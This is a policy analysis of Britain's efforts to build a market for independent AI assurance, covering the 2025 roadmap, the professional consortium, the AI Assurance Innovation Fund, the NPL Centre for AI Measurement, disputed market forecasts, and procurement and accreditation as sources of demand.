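# Public funding to build a market of independent AI evaluators and auditors

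## What AI assurance is and why governments want a market for it

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It covers testing the system, auditing the company behind it, certification and advice. Developers routinely test their own products, and some customers test them again. Since 2021 the British government has been trying to grow an industry of independent firms that examine AI systems for a fee. Other countries have begun similar efforts. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot in February 2025 that pairs assurance firms with organisations using generative AI, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

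Britain's specialist AI assurance firms sell mainly to customers in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, who mostly need assurance for ordinary products. The government also wants the industry to be ready for the risks of far more capable systems. People disagree about whether firms that depend on everyday compliance work can prepare for those risks, and the answer depends partly on what the industry consists of today.

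### The terms, applied to a recruitment tool

Suppose a software company sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The software company is the developer, and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

An *evaluation* measures some property of the program. An evaluator could submit 1,000 invented applications twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and count how many of each reach the shortlist. If 300 of the men's applications and 240 of the women's reach it, the gap is six percentage points. Deciding whether six points is too many requires a criterion from outside the test, such as a legal rule or a technical standard.

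An *audit* compares evidence with criteria of that sort. The auditor would use the figures above, and would also check where the training data came from, who at the software company can alter the ranking, and whether the supermarket's recruiters ever read the applications at the bottom of the list. Some audits involve much more work than others. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was the first official study of the market. It found that larger providers tend to audit a system over its whole life and write recommendations for the particular client, while smaller ones tend to offer more hands-off audits of governance, meaning the client's rules and procedures.

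*Certification* is a formal statement by a third party that something meets a stated standard. It could cover the ranking program, the method for testing it for bias, the individual auditor, or the way the software company runs itself. Certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, cover only the last of these. A company can hold one because it keeps proper records, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, and still sell a program that ranks women too low.

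In *accreditation*, an authorised body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. In Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service. The supermarket never deals with UKAS, but it can trust a certificate more when UKAS has checked the certifier. In November 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. Ten months later the government reported that none of the certificates then available for competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

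The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, notes that AI assurance services are also called auditing and assessment, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses the term "AI risk management". The definition of assurance in Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* matches the British one almost word for word. It is broad enough to include a consultant who helps the software company draft an AI policy without testing anything, and such consultants count towards the market figures discussed below.

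### Who does the assessing

The developer knows most about the program, including what data went into it, which faults turned up in testing, and what the engineers changed afterwards. DSIT suggests that this closeness may explain why AI developers are the largest group of assurance suppliers in Britain. But the developer also wants to sell the program. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), which argues for compulsory outside assessment of general-purpose models in the EU, compares internal testing to writing and marking one's own exam, and cites Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as cases where profit overrode internal checks. DSIT adds that developers may lack the legal or sociological expertise the job needs and may tolerate more risk than the people who live with the results.

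The supermarket knows things the developer does not, such as who applies for its jobs and how its recruiters use the ranking. But it can seldom see inside the program, and it cannot always insist on evidence. Soder and Oueslati contrast European start-ups with car manufacturers, which have enough leverage to demand certificates from their suppliers. A small firm that builds on a large developer's model usually has to accept the terms it is offered.

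A third-party assessor is independent of both and starts with the least knowledge. The UK government lists what such an assessor may need: the intended limits of the system's use, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and the documents on how the firm governs it. Access ranges from the system's full inner workings, which engineers call white-box access, to paperwork alone. An assessor who sees only paperwork can tell little about how the program treats applicants. Clients withhold information for commercial reasons, and some don't routinely record it in a form they could share.

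In focus groups that DSIT commissioned, participants said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated developer. The groups had 35 members, so their views are thin evidence of public opinion. They also don't show whether people would consider an outside assessor paid by the developer independent enough, a question that a later section covers.

### Everyday assurance and frontier assessment

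Assessing the recruitment tool is an example of everyday assurance, which checks ordinary AI products for reliability, bias, privacy, security and legal compliance. Frontier assessment examines the most capable models and their developers for risks of catastrophic harm, such as loss of human control or aid to biological or cyber attacks.

| | Everyday assurance | Frontier assessment |
|---|---|---|
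| Usual buyer | A firm that sells or uses an AI product | The developer of the model, or a government |
| Question | Does this product work reliably, fairly and lawfully in this use? | Could this model, or a lapse by its developer, contribute to a catastrophe? |
| Evidence | Error rates, outcomes by group, security checks, management records | Expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, attacks on safeguards, review of the developer's security and risk management |
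| Access | Often outputs and documents, sometimes data and the model | Deep access to the model, ideally before release, and to confidential company records |
| Cost of a mistake | Unfair treatment, fines, lost business; often possible to correct | Possibly mass casualties; mostly borne by outsiders and impossible to undo |

The biggest difference is in the evidence. Thousands of people apply for supermarket jobs, so an assessor can measure how the hiring program treated them and, if the measurement was wrong, repeat it the next year. The catastrophes that concern a frontier assessor have not happened, so the assessor has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether biologists working with a model get further on a dangerous task than biologists without it. When specialists fail to draw out a dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the specialists may not have tried hard enough. Soder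 and Oueslati point out that tests of general-purpose models leave assessors great discretion over method, so the results depend partly on the assessor's skill and honesty.

The object of study also differs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, which are broader than the behaviour of one model. Most everyday buyers are also unfamiliar with the techniques. Of the British business leaders DSIT surveyed, 98% knew of risk assessments and 94% of compliance audits, but only 35% knew of red teaming, a staple of frontier work in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

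The two can overlap. The recruitment program may run on a frontier developer's general-purpose model, and the supermarket would then have an interest in how well someone examined that model. Government bodies have nonetheless kept the two mostly separate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, confines itself to security risks from advanced AI and to developers' evaluations, while the UK government says the assurance programme covers everything from the developer to the final user.

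### Why the market may not grow unaided

Even if assurance is useful, firms may buy too little of it without public help. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a summary by the consultancy that DSIT hired to size the industry, names four barriers that keep the market below its potential: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. These barriers work in different ways and need different remedies.

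Buyers have trouble telling good assurance from bad. Suppose a thorough audit of the recruitment program costs £50,000 to carry out and is worth £80,000 to the supermarket, while a superficial one costs £5,000 and is worth £10,000. If the two reports look alike and the supermarket thinks either equally likely, it will pay at most £45,000, the average of the two values. That is less than a thorough audit costs to carry out, so the thorough auditors leave. Buyers then realise that only superficial work remains, and the price falls towards £10,000. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same process in the market for used cars.

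British buyers seem to face this problem. DSIT concedes that the quality of the available tools and services is unclear, and it cites a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38% of the AI governance tools examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated problematic metrics. That figure covers only the tools the Forum chose to review, so it is a reason for concern about the field but not an estimate of how much British assurance is bad. The usual remedy is a trustworthy mark of quality. Members of DSIT's focus groups said they look for a familiar brand or a kitemark and have little wish to study the assurance behind it.

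Test methods pose a different problem because they are largely public goods. A firm might spend a year working out how to detect age bias in ranking software. If it publishes the method, rivals can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, outsiders cannot check its results or compare them with anyone else's. Either way, the firm earns only part of what the method is worth to society, so it invests too little. The UK government says market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak, and it has paid for some directly. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge gave over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits, whose solutions are now public.

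The people whom assurance protects are often not the ones who buy it. An applicant whom the program wrongly ranks low will probably never find out, and she has no contract with the software company. The supermarket buys only enough assurance to protect itself, mainly from embarrassment and legal trouble. Any further benefit to applicants is what economists call a positive externality, and nobody pays for it. This is consistent with DSIT's evidence that most users of assurance sought it to limit damage to their reputations, and that consumers' buying decisions gave businesses no clear signal about which risks to reduce.

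Uncertainty and poor coordination make all of this worse. In *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the incoming British government, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) observed that a start-up has to invest before it knows which rules will apply, which products buyers will want, or whether there will be any demand. They asked for £10 million in seed grants and another £50 million in "pull" payments, such as prizes, which the state makes only after a firm solves a specified problem.

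Grants and prizes of this kind pay for methods, and a quality mark helps buyers choose. Neither gives the supermarket a reason to spend its own money on protecting strangers. To create that reason, a government needs to impose a legal duty, set a condition in its contracts or offer the buyer a subsidy. The problem is much larger in frontier assessment, where almost all the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the transaction. Public funding could therefore increase the supply of assessors and still leave frontier work without customers.

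Some researchers are more optimistic about private demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), a study of whether assurance should become a profession, cites earlier research that identified market forces as a possibly strong incentive to improve assurance and expand the industry. For example, a developer with credible evidence can win a contract from a nervous buyer.

Governments also want this market for economic growth, a motive separate from correcting market failure. An Imperial College London report on AI security lists growth among the benefits the British government sees in third-party assurance, along with legal compliance and the adoption of AI in defence and security. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called assurance "an economic activity in its own right" in his foreword to DSIT's study. The growth argument for public money depends on the forecasts for the industry,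 whereas market failure can justify funding however small the industry is.

### What the British figures count

DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain in 2024, with 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added, the value of what an industry produces minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. Relative to the size of each country's economy, that made the British market larger than the American, German or French one.

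The 524 comprise 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other lines of business, 33 in-house adopters (organisations that use AI and do assurance work themselves) and 84 specialists. Assurance is part of the specialists' core business, and they produced £0.36 billion of the GVA. Developers and in-house adopters make up almost half the count. Developers can assess other companies' systems, but the total does not separate this from work on their own products.

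Not all the specialists are assessors either. DSIT separates the technical tools that suppliers sell from their consulting, training and procedural help, and a firm can do well selling both without ever giving an independent verdict. Specialists and developers together employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 companies, including the diversified firms. That is an average of two to three people each. In its roadmap, the UK government says that third-party firms are a relatively small portion of the market but gives no number for them. It also cites both "over 524 companies" and "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms", attributing the smaller figure to the 2024 analysis, and does not reconcile the two.

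Growth to date is also hard to measure. DSIT compares its count of 84 specialist firms with 17 two years earlier and concludes that the market has grown significantly. The 17 come from DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023*, which surveyed the AI industry in general, while the 84 come from Frontier Economics, which searched specifically for assurance firms. Some of the increase may therefore be due to the more targeted search.

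The market forecasts are less well supported than the count. In November 2024 the UK government announced that the market could grow six-fold to more than £6.5 billion by 2035. Frontier Economics had reached that figure (£6.53 billion) by assuming that the growth of the previous five years would continue even if many barriers remained. By September 2025 the government had almost tripled the forecast to "over £18.8 billion GVA by 2035" if the country overcame the barriers to widespread AI adoption. It did not show how it calculated this. A ministerial statement of the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gave the figure as a maximum instead of a minimum, "as much as £18.8 billion". Wired-Gov's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still used the figure in June 2026, as "nearly £19 billion".

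The assurance market would have to grow by about 30% a year for 11 years to get from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion in 2035. The older forecast requires growth of 18% to 19% a year. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the GVA of the entire British AI sector in 2024 at £11.8 billion, so the forecast would make assurance alone about 60% larger than the whole sector was then. This is not absurd, because the sector's GVA doubled in that year. But assurance in 2024 was equal to roughly 9% of the sector, and at that ratio £18.8 billion of assurance implies an AI sector of some £220 billion. The forecast is in effect a prediction about AI adoption and contains very little about assurance itself.

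Cyber security, a common comparison in this debate, may also be a smaller precedent for a large AI assurance industry than it looks. Kyle's foreword values Britain's "mature assurance ecosystem for cyber security" at nearly £4 billion. An earlier independent report, published by the UK government, gives nearly £4 billion as the 2019 contribution of the whole cyber security industry, which had 43,000 full-time workers. If Kyle's figure comes from that estimate, assurance accounts for only part of it.

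### The $276 billion forecast

Advocates outside government often quote a much larger sum, a world market of $276 billion by 2030. Soder and Oueslati cite it as the estimated annual value of AI assurance. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways use it to calculate that British companies could earn almost $24 billion (£18 billion) a year by 2030 if Britain had the same share as it did of the global cyber security market in 2022, about 8.5%. That is close to the official figure of £18.8 billion, but it measures revenue rather than GVA and is for a date five years earlier.

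The $276 billion figure comes from a Juniper Ventures model in which the market grows from $1.6 billion in 2023, more than doubling every year for seven years. Juniper is a San Francisco firm that invests only in AI assurance, according to DNV, a company with a long history in industrial safety standards that has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund. Such an investor gains from a large forecast, which doesn't make the forecast wrong but is a reason to want its assumptions spelled out. People who repeat the figure seldom include those assumptions.

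Much of the market's size comes from Juniper's broad definition. Its category, "AI assurance technology", has five parts: techniques for aligning AI systems with their developers' goals, security for AI systems and hardware, auditing tools, risk-management tools, and the authentication of AI-generated content and AI agents. These include tamper-proof enclosures for chips, firewalls for AI models and content moderation software. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledge that the category includes technologies that are in their infancy or do not yet exist. Third-party audits are a small part of it.

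Narrower forecasts are far lower. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) puts worldwide spending on AI governance at $492 million in 2026 and a little over $1 billion in 2030. For the security of AI systems, one of Juniper's five parts, Gartner (2026) expects almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Even if that doubled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $31 billion in 2030, a ninth of Juniper's total. Gartner's governance figure is also hard to reconcile with the British one, since DSIT's £1.01 billion for Britain alone in 2024 is more than twice the worldwide spending on AI governance that Gartner expects in 2026.

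## Britain's programme since 2021

In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that advised on data and AI, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*. It was the first British plan for an assurance industry, and the unit hoped for a thriving one within five years. The plan covered six areas. The first was demand, meaning that companies that build, sell or use AI should understand their risks well enough to want outside evidence of them. The others were a competitive market, common standards, an accountable profession, regulatory requirements specific enough for an assessor to check, and better links between industry and independent researchers.

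In its market study of November 2024, DSIT published figures on the industry and promised a second roadmap, on third-party firms. The UK government published that roadmap in September 2025, after holding roundtables with industry, regulators and standards bodies and commissioning research on how British assurance might interact with the EU's AI Act. The new roadmap replaced the six areas with four barriers, which do not include a lack of demand, and an action to address each.

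### Four barriers and four actions

The roadmap begins with quality, which buyers find hard to judge while technical standards are still in development. In response, DSIT promised to convene a consortium to work towards a recognised AI assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics.

Skilled auditors are also scarce. Auditing the recruitment program described earlier requires knowledge of machine learning, law, governance and technical standards, and assurance firms, particularly small ones, told officials that they struggle to find people who have it. DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, found no clear route into AI auditing. Firms train their own auditors because relevant outside courses are expensive and few have practical value. DSIT and the institute also found that auditors of governance rely more on leadership and strategy,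 while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. The government plans a skills and competencies framework that sets out what assurance work requires, and will then consider whether to invest in training.

The government considered three remedies for poor access to information. One is the secure enclave, a closed computing environment in which an assessor can test a model without exposing confidential material. AISI, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted such enclaves. The other two are a transparency standard such as IEEE 7001 and guidance on what clients should share. The government chose the mildest course. The consortium will map what information each kind of assurance needs, guidelines will follow, and ministers will look for ways to put them into practice later. The map would help clients who keep poor records or fear sharing too much, but it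 would do little about those who know what the assessor wants and refuse for commercial reasons.

The last barrier is a lack of innovation. The government expected AI to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks soon, and it thought private investment in new assurance methods was too low to keep up. It therefore announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to help organisations identify and address the risks of "high-capability AI systems". The first round was to open in spring 2026.

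All four actions aim to increase the supply of assurance or improve its quality. The closest the roadmap comes to subsidising buyers is a promise to explore paying for assurance pilots at the government's AI Adoption Hubs. A supermarket that distrusts today's auditors may hire better ones, but the roadmap gives it no new reason to pay for protecting job applicants.

### Why the government chose a profession

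The government considered three ways to assure buyers of an auditor's quality: certifying individual auditors, certifying auditing methods, and accrediting auditing firms. Certification of AI products themselves was out of scope. It concluded that building a profession of certified auditors had the greatest near-term potential, and that the market was too immature to get the full benefit of the other two.

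Certifying audit methods would have some advantages. BSI, the national standards body, already sells an algorithm auditing service that uses an international standard for measuring bias. If other firms could be certified against that standard, their bias audits would be easier to compare and perhaps easier to sell abroad. The government objected that auditors combine methods differently for each client, and that a certificate might imply agreement on best practice where none exists. Certification would also make firms slower to change their methods as the field advances.

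The government worried about cost as well. It cited a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying cyber security products, in which certification took six months to a year on average and many firms opted out because of the price. The comparison is loose, because a security company may have to certify one product after another, while an assurance firm could use a single certified method with many clients.

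The government thought assurance services were too varied for one set of accreditation requirements to fit every firm, and the standards that accredited firms could work to were few and narrow. It thought accredited certification of an assurance firm's own management system was more promising in the near term.

The model for a profession is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard for judging competence across cyber security specialisms. The government proposed to start with auditing, one of the more mature parts of AI assurance. The skills framework and the training had to come first, so it did not propose a regulated body straight away.

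Certifying people instead of methods makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, because a competent person can drop an outdated test as soon as a better one appears, while a certificate for the old test remains valid until it expires. But the objection to certifying methods also applies to certifying people. An examiner can't certify a competent bias auditor until somebody decides what a competent bias audit contains, and the government concedes that best practice is still emerging and that the necessary mix of skills is unclear.

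Certifying individuals also leaves out much of what determines an audit's quality, because the firm decides how many days to spend on the work, whether to accept a client's limits on access, and what to do with an unwelcome finding. A code of ethics gives an employee grounds to object, but if the code is voluntary, the employer can hire someone who never signed it. Arthur Andersen employed many qualified accountants, and its audits of Enron still failed. Accreditation applies to the firm itself, and the accrediting body examines the firm's impartiality as well as its competence.

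The case for certifying individuals first is even weaker in frontier assessment. A developer that gives outsiders an unreleased model has to trust their organisation's computers, security and handling of secrets, none of which a personal certificate covers. The opinion piece *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes a scheme for firms instead. AISI would help define what the state needs from domestic assessors of AI in critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would certify the firms that met those requirements. Government buyers would then have a list of suppliers, and the firms would have a quality mark to show private clients.

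The proposal misdescribes UKAS, which accredits certifiers, laboratories and inspectors but does not certify anything itself. This is easy to fix, for example by having UKAS accredit the firms as testing laboratories. It will be harder to write requirements for a field without settled standards, the same difficulty that deterred the government. Unlike the roadmap, the proposal connects the quality mark to a customer, which is a clear advantage.

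### The consortium and its first year

DSIT convened the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after announcing it, for an initial year. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads the consortium, and BCS fellow Emma McGuigan chairs it. The other core organisations are UKAS, BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. Two experts sit as individuals: Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Adam Leon Smith, deputy chair of the national committee on AI standards.

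Most of these bodies set standards, check compliance with them or represent professionals. The core group does not include AISI, any specialist AI assurance firm or any company that mainly buys assurance. Industry contributes through an advisory group under techUK, the technology trade association, and BCS mentions observers without naming them. Some members have a commercial interest in the result. BSI sells AI audits, and BCS had called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it was chosen to lead the work. Such interests are common when a profession organises itself, but they are a reason to examine closely any recommendation that practitioners pay for registration.

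BCS lists five workstreams, each with something to deliver in the first year:

- Skills and competencies: a framework for assurance professionals that takes account of existing ones in cyber security, data science and internal audit.
- Code of ethics and registration: a voluntary code with government backing, and a process for recognising people who follow it, probably a professional register.
- Information access: a statement of what assessors need to see for different types of work.
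- Data standards and international interoperability: recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how the British framework should fit with those of the EU and the US.
- Building the profession: recommendations on growth, and a paper on whether practitioners should eventually be certified or registered.

The first three carry out the government's roadmap, but the consortium is moving faster on registration. The government planned to leave any register until the code and the skills framework were in place, whereas BCS wants a registration process in the first year.

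Finished results are hard to find. techUK's *One year on* (2026), which announced a summit for 28 September, describes work on the code, the skills framework and the information map as "underway". Summit participants were to test the "emerging" skills framework against their own experience, so a draft probably existed. techUK still listed the lack of an agreed competency framework and a professional body among the sector's problems. The consortium's first year ends in June 2027.

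### The £11 million fund and the £10.5 million Centre

On 29 January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reported the investment as £10.5 million. A contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026), confirms that figure, excluding VAT, for the four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year. The department gave NPL the contract without a competition, citing technical reasons for using a single supplier and a lack of reasonable alternatives. An earlier notice from the department dates the decision to 7 January.

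The contract is almost as large as the £11 million fund, and official statements conflict on whether the fund paid for it. On the day of the announcement, NPL called the Centre "a cornerstone of the AI Assurance Innovation Fund" and said the Centre would deliver the fund's objectives. The same day, the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), listed the fund and the Centre separately and repeated the government's promise that the fund's first round would open in spring.

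Ministers' answers in March were no clearer. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, again lists the fund beside the Centre. A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd had answered a question about support for AI assurance start-ups, which the fund might be expected to help. Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), mentions the Centre, the Sovereign AI Unit and a planned scheme for supervised trials of AI products, but not the fund.

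By the end of spring there was no sign of a first round. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry from July, lists the fund as active but shows no awards. In September techUK described the Centre as a way to deliver the fund's objectives, but also planned a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

The Centre's contract may have used up nearly all of the fund, leaving £500,000 for everyone else, or nothing if the £11 million also had to cover VAT, which brings the contract to £12.6 million. The similar sums, NPL's wording and the missing spring round all suggest this. Alternatively, the two budgets may be separate, in which case the government has committed £21.5 million, more than half of which it has yet to distribute. No published account settles the question. NPL may also pass on some of its own money, since one of its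 four tasks under the contract is to help industry develop and validate new assurance products.

On either reading, the only identifiable recipient as of December 2026 is a government-owned laboratory. Assurance firms can seek to collaborate with the Centre or join its network. In the programme for a 10 November event, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL promised details of "future funding and support opportunities", which suggests that there was still nothing to apply for.

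| Scheme | Public money | Recipients | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Over £500,000 | Four teams | Ended in March 2025 |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | None known, apart from any share that went to NPL | First round due in spring 2026; no sign that it opened |
| Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million before VAT | NPL | Runs to March 2030; grants to others only a future prospect |
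| Sovereign AI strategic assets grants | £9 million in the first round | Builders of datasets and automated laboratories | First round closed in June 2026; larger one planned |

### What the Centre will measure

NPL specialises in metrology, the science of measurement, and the recruitment program shows why that might be useful. The bias test described earlier found a gap of six percentage points between 1,000 applications under men's names and 1,000 under women's. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, chance alone means the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between two and ten points. A report that gives only the six-point figure omits this uncertainty, and readers also can't tell from it whether the invented applications resemble those the supermarket actually receives.

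Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, likewise argues that users of any AI test need to know its conditions, the uncertainty in its result and how far that result applies elsewhere. These problems are more severe for frontier assessors, so better ways of defining what a test measures and stating its uncertainty could help them too, even if NPL develops the methods on ordinary products.

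The fund, however, was meant to address the risks of highly capable systems directly, and in March Narayan still described it as a fund for "the most capable AI systems". The NPL contract partly keeps that aim. One of its four tasks is research on evaluation and performance measures "with a focus on highly capable AI systems". The other three, which don't specify that focus, are to speed up the creation of testing tools, support industry, and share knowledge.

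By the launch, there was little public sign of this aim. NPL described three areas of work (measurement science, helping industry try out assurance methods, and coordinating the wider sector) without mentioning highly capable systems. Its own two speakers on measurement protocols specialise in biometrics, including police facial recognition, and in data quality. AISI's deputy director for strategy joined a panel, as did Advai, a London company that tests AI for businesses and defence customers. The event programme is weak evidence of NPL's research plans, and NPL may yet do substantial work on frontier models, but it had not publicly committed to working on any particular frontier risk.

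The Centre's priorities were still undecided that autumn, five months into the contract. Crick reports that NPL ran a call for evidence from early September to 9 October to help decide which testing problems the Centre should tackle first. NPL asked developers, assurance firms, buyers, researchers and regulators where testing falls short and where public support would help.

The published performance targets don't push NPL towards frontier work either. Each year, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology requires at least three research outputs and three events or other external engagements. It also requires at least three collaborative projects or industry events in total, plus a few training or outreach events for schools, small firms or communities. NPL could meet all of these targets without examining a frontier model or helping any assurance product reach the market. The contract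 may contain more demanding milestones that the notice leaves out.

### Grants that assessors could apply for

The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the UK government ran from 2024, is the only completed scheme that paid for new assurance methods through open competition. Its four winning teams received about £125,000 each on average and worked on everyday assurance in healthcare, recruitment, financial services and higher education. The challenge encouraged them to treat bias as a social as well as a statistical problem, and to work with regulators. The resulting methods are public, but publishing them doesn't by itself bring assessors any customers.

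The government has more recently begun to offer funding for assurance as a strategic industry. The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies, and "AI Trust Integrity and Assurance" is one of the six focus areas in the Sovereign AI Fund's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* (2026). The first round offered £9 million in grants of £1 million to £9 million each, enough for at most nine projects. Applications opened in April and closed on 5 June.

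Few assessors could have used the funding round, because it paid only for datasets and automated laboratories and excluded ordinary running costs. An assurance firm could have applied to build a large set of test cases for other companies to share, but not to hire more testers. If the firm meant to profit from the dataset, it would normally have had to raise half the cost from private sources, or 30% in exceptional cases. The Sovereign AI Fund intends to launch a larger programme of up to £160 million, subject to approval, and may add other types of asset. If evaluation tools or secure test facilities became eligible, the grants would be much more useful to assessors, including those who work on frontier models.

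### The programme after DSIT

In July 2026, a month after the consortium's launch, Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT, the department that had written the roadmap, signed the NPL contract and convened the consortium. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that Narayan, the programme's minister, kept the AI brief and gained a place at cabinet meetings.

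The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office. It also lists a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but does not mention assurance. That policy may have moved to the new department. The best clue is that the department's official leading on AI adoption and the growth of the AI sector gave the government's keynote speech at the Centre's launch in November.

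If her team is now responsible for assurance policy, the reorganisation has separated it from frontier testing. DSIT had been responsible for both. The business department has an interest in assurance that helps companies adopt AI, while the Cabinet Office has the staff who know how to test frontier models. AISI's place on the launch panel suggests that officials cooperate across departments, but no single department now has both the budget for growing the market and the expertise that the fund was supposed to draw on.

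Funding for frontier testing has continued to grow. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI, part of it for developing technical standards, and a £25 million challenge fund for companies in AI and cyber security. Some assessors may be able to compete for the challenge fund, but the package's security measures included no money specifically for the assurance market. AISI's new work on standards could supply some of the requirements that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want for domestic assessors, but they acknowledge that supporting an industry would go beyond AISI's present remit. Ministers would have to widen that remit, and the Cabinet Office and the business department would then have to agree on who does what.

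## Procurement, accreditation and legal duties as sources of demand

Grants pay for ways of testing AI but don't give anyone a reason to buy the tests, and vendors lose little by offering no evidence. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that a car dealer who refused to state a car's stopping distance would lose the sale, while an AI vendor who in effect answers a security question with "trust us" loses nothing. Resaro's business is testing AI systems, so it has an interest in this argument.

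Governments can create customers for AI assurance by requiring it in their own contracts or by law. Accreditation lets a buyer or regulator ask for a certificate without having to judge the certifier, but it does not compel anyone to buy assurance.

### How a tender condition works

A government department buying the recruitment program described earlier could reject any bid without an independent bias audit, or give extra marks to bids that include one. It could also choose a supplier first and require the audit before the program goes live.

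The timing of the audit affects who pays. If five companies bid and each must already have a thorough audit, at the £50,000 assumed earlier, they spend £250,000 between them and four get no contract. The losing bidders can show their audits to other customers, but small companies may choose not to bid. If only the winner needs an audit, the cost is £50,000, and the assessor can test the program on the kind of applicants the department gets. But by then the department has settled on a supplier and will be reluctant to start again if the result is bad.

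The department also has to define an acceptable audit, because bidders will look for the cheapest one that meets the terms. If the tender requires only "independent evidence of fairness", a superficial audit will qualify, and the condition will expand the market for poor assurance. A better condition specifies a measure and a threshold. Partnership on AI and Resaro explain why measures and thresholds are difficult to reuse across contracts. Fairness in a hiring tool may mean equal opportunity for different groups, while in a chatbot it may concern biased language. A chatbot for staff also needs weaker defences against manipulation than one open to the public.

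A purchasing officer who is short of time may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of product tests, since it is easy to check whether a bidder has one. Procurement could then lead to many certificates of good management but few product tests.

Britain has already used tender conditions in cyber security. Since 2014 central government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for certain contracts, such as those that involve personal data. For the basic certificate, the supplier fills in a questionnaire and a certifier reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests. Both certificates create paid work for certifiers, but only Cyber Essentials Plus gives them practice in testing.

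### Which governments ask for independent evidence

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to obtain a peer review of higher-impact systems, including those they buy, and to publish the review or a summary. The reviewer can be a contracted firm, an academic or a government expert, so only some of the reviews create business for assessors. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in April 2025 to test high-impact AI before using it, but agencies can do the testing themselves. Neither rule requires vendors to hire an assessor.

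There is little evidence of uptake. In a June 2026 article, techUK reported that procurement teams were "beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation", that investors were requiring evidence of assurance and that insurers were taking it into account. The article includes no count of contracts, and techUK's members include companies that sell assurance. Such a contractual obligation can also be just a supplier's promise to follow a policy, with no outside check.

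Another report in the Partnership on AI series, on why demand for external assurance is too low, recommends that governments require assurance in procurement and public funding. This suggests that such requirements are still uncommon, so for now procurement is more a potential source of demand than an existing one.

### One certificate, from UKAS to the client

Accreditation has advanced further. In November 2025 BSI announced that it had become the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for AI management systems (BSI, 2025). In May 2026 it certified Accelleo, a British company that supplies AI to the defence sector (BSI, *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification*, 2026).

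UKAS accredits certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that certify management systems of any kind. It also observes certifiers' audits, and in September 2025 it was doing so in Britain, the US, China and India.

The extra rules for AI are in ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, reproduces many of them in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

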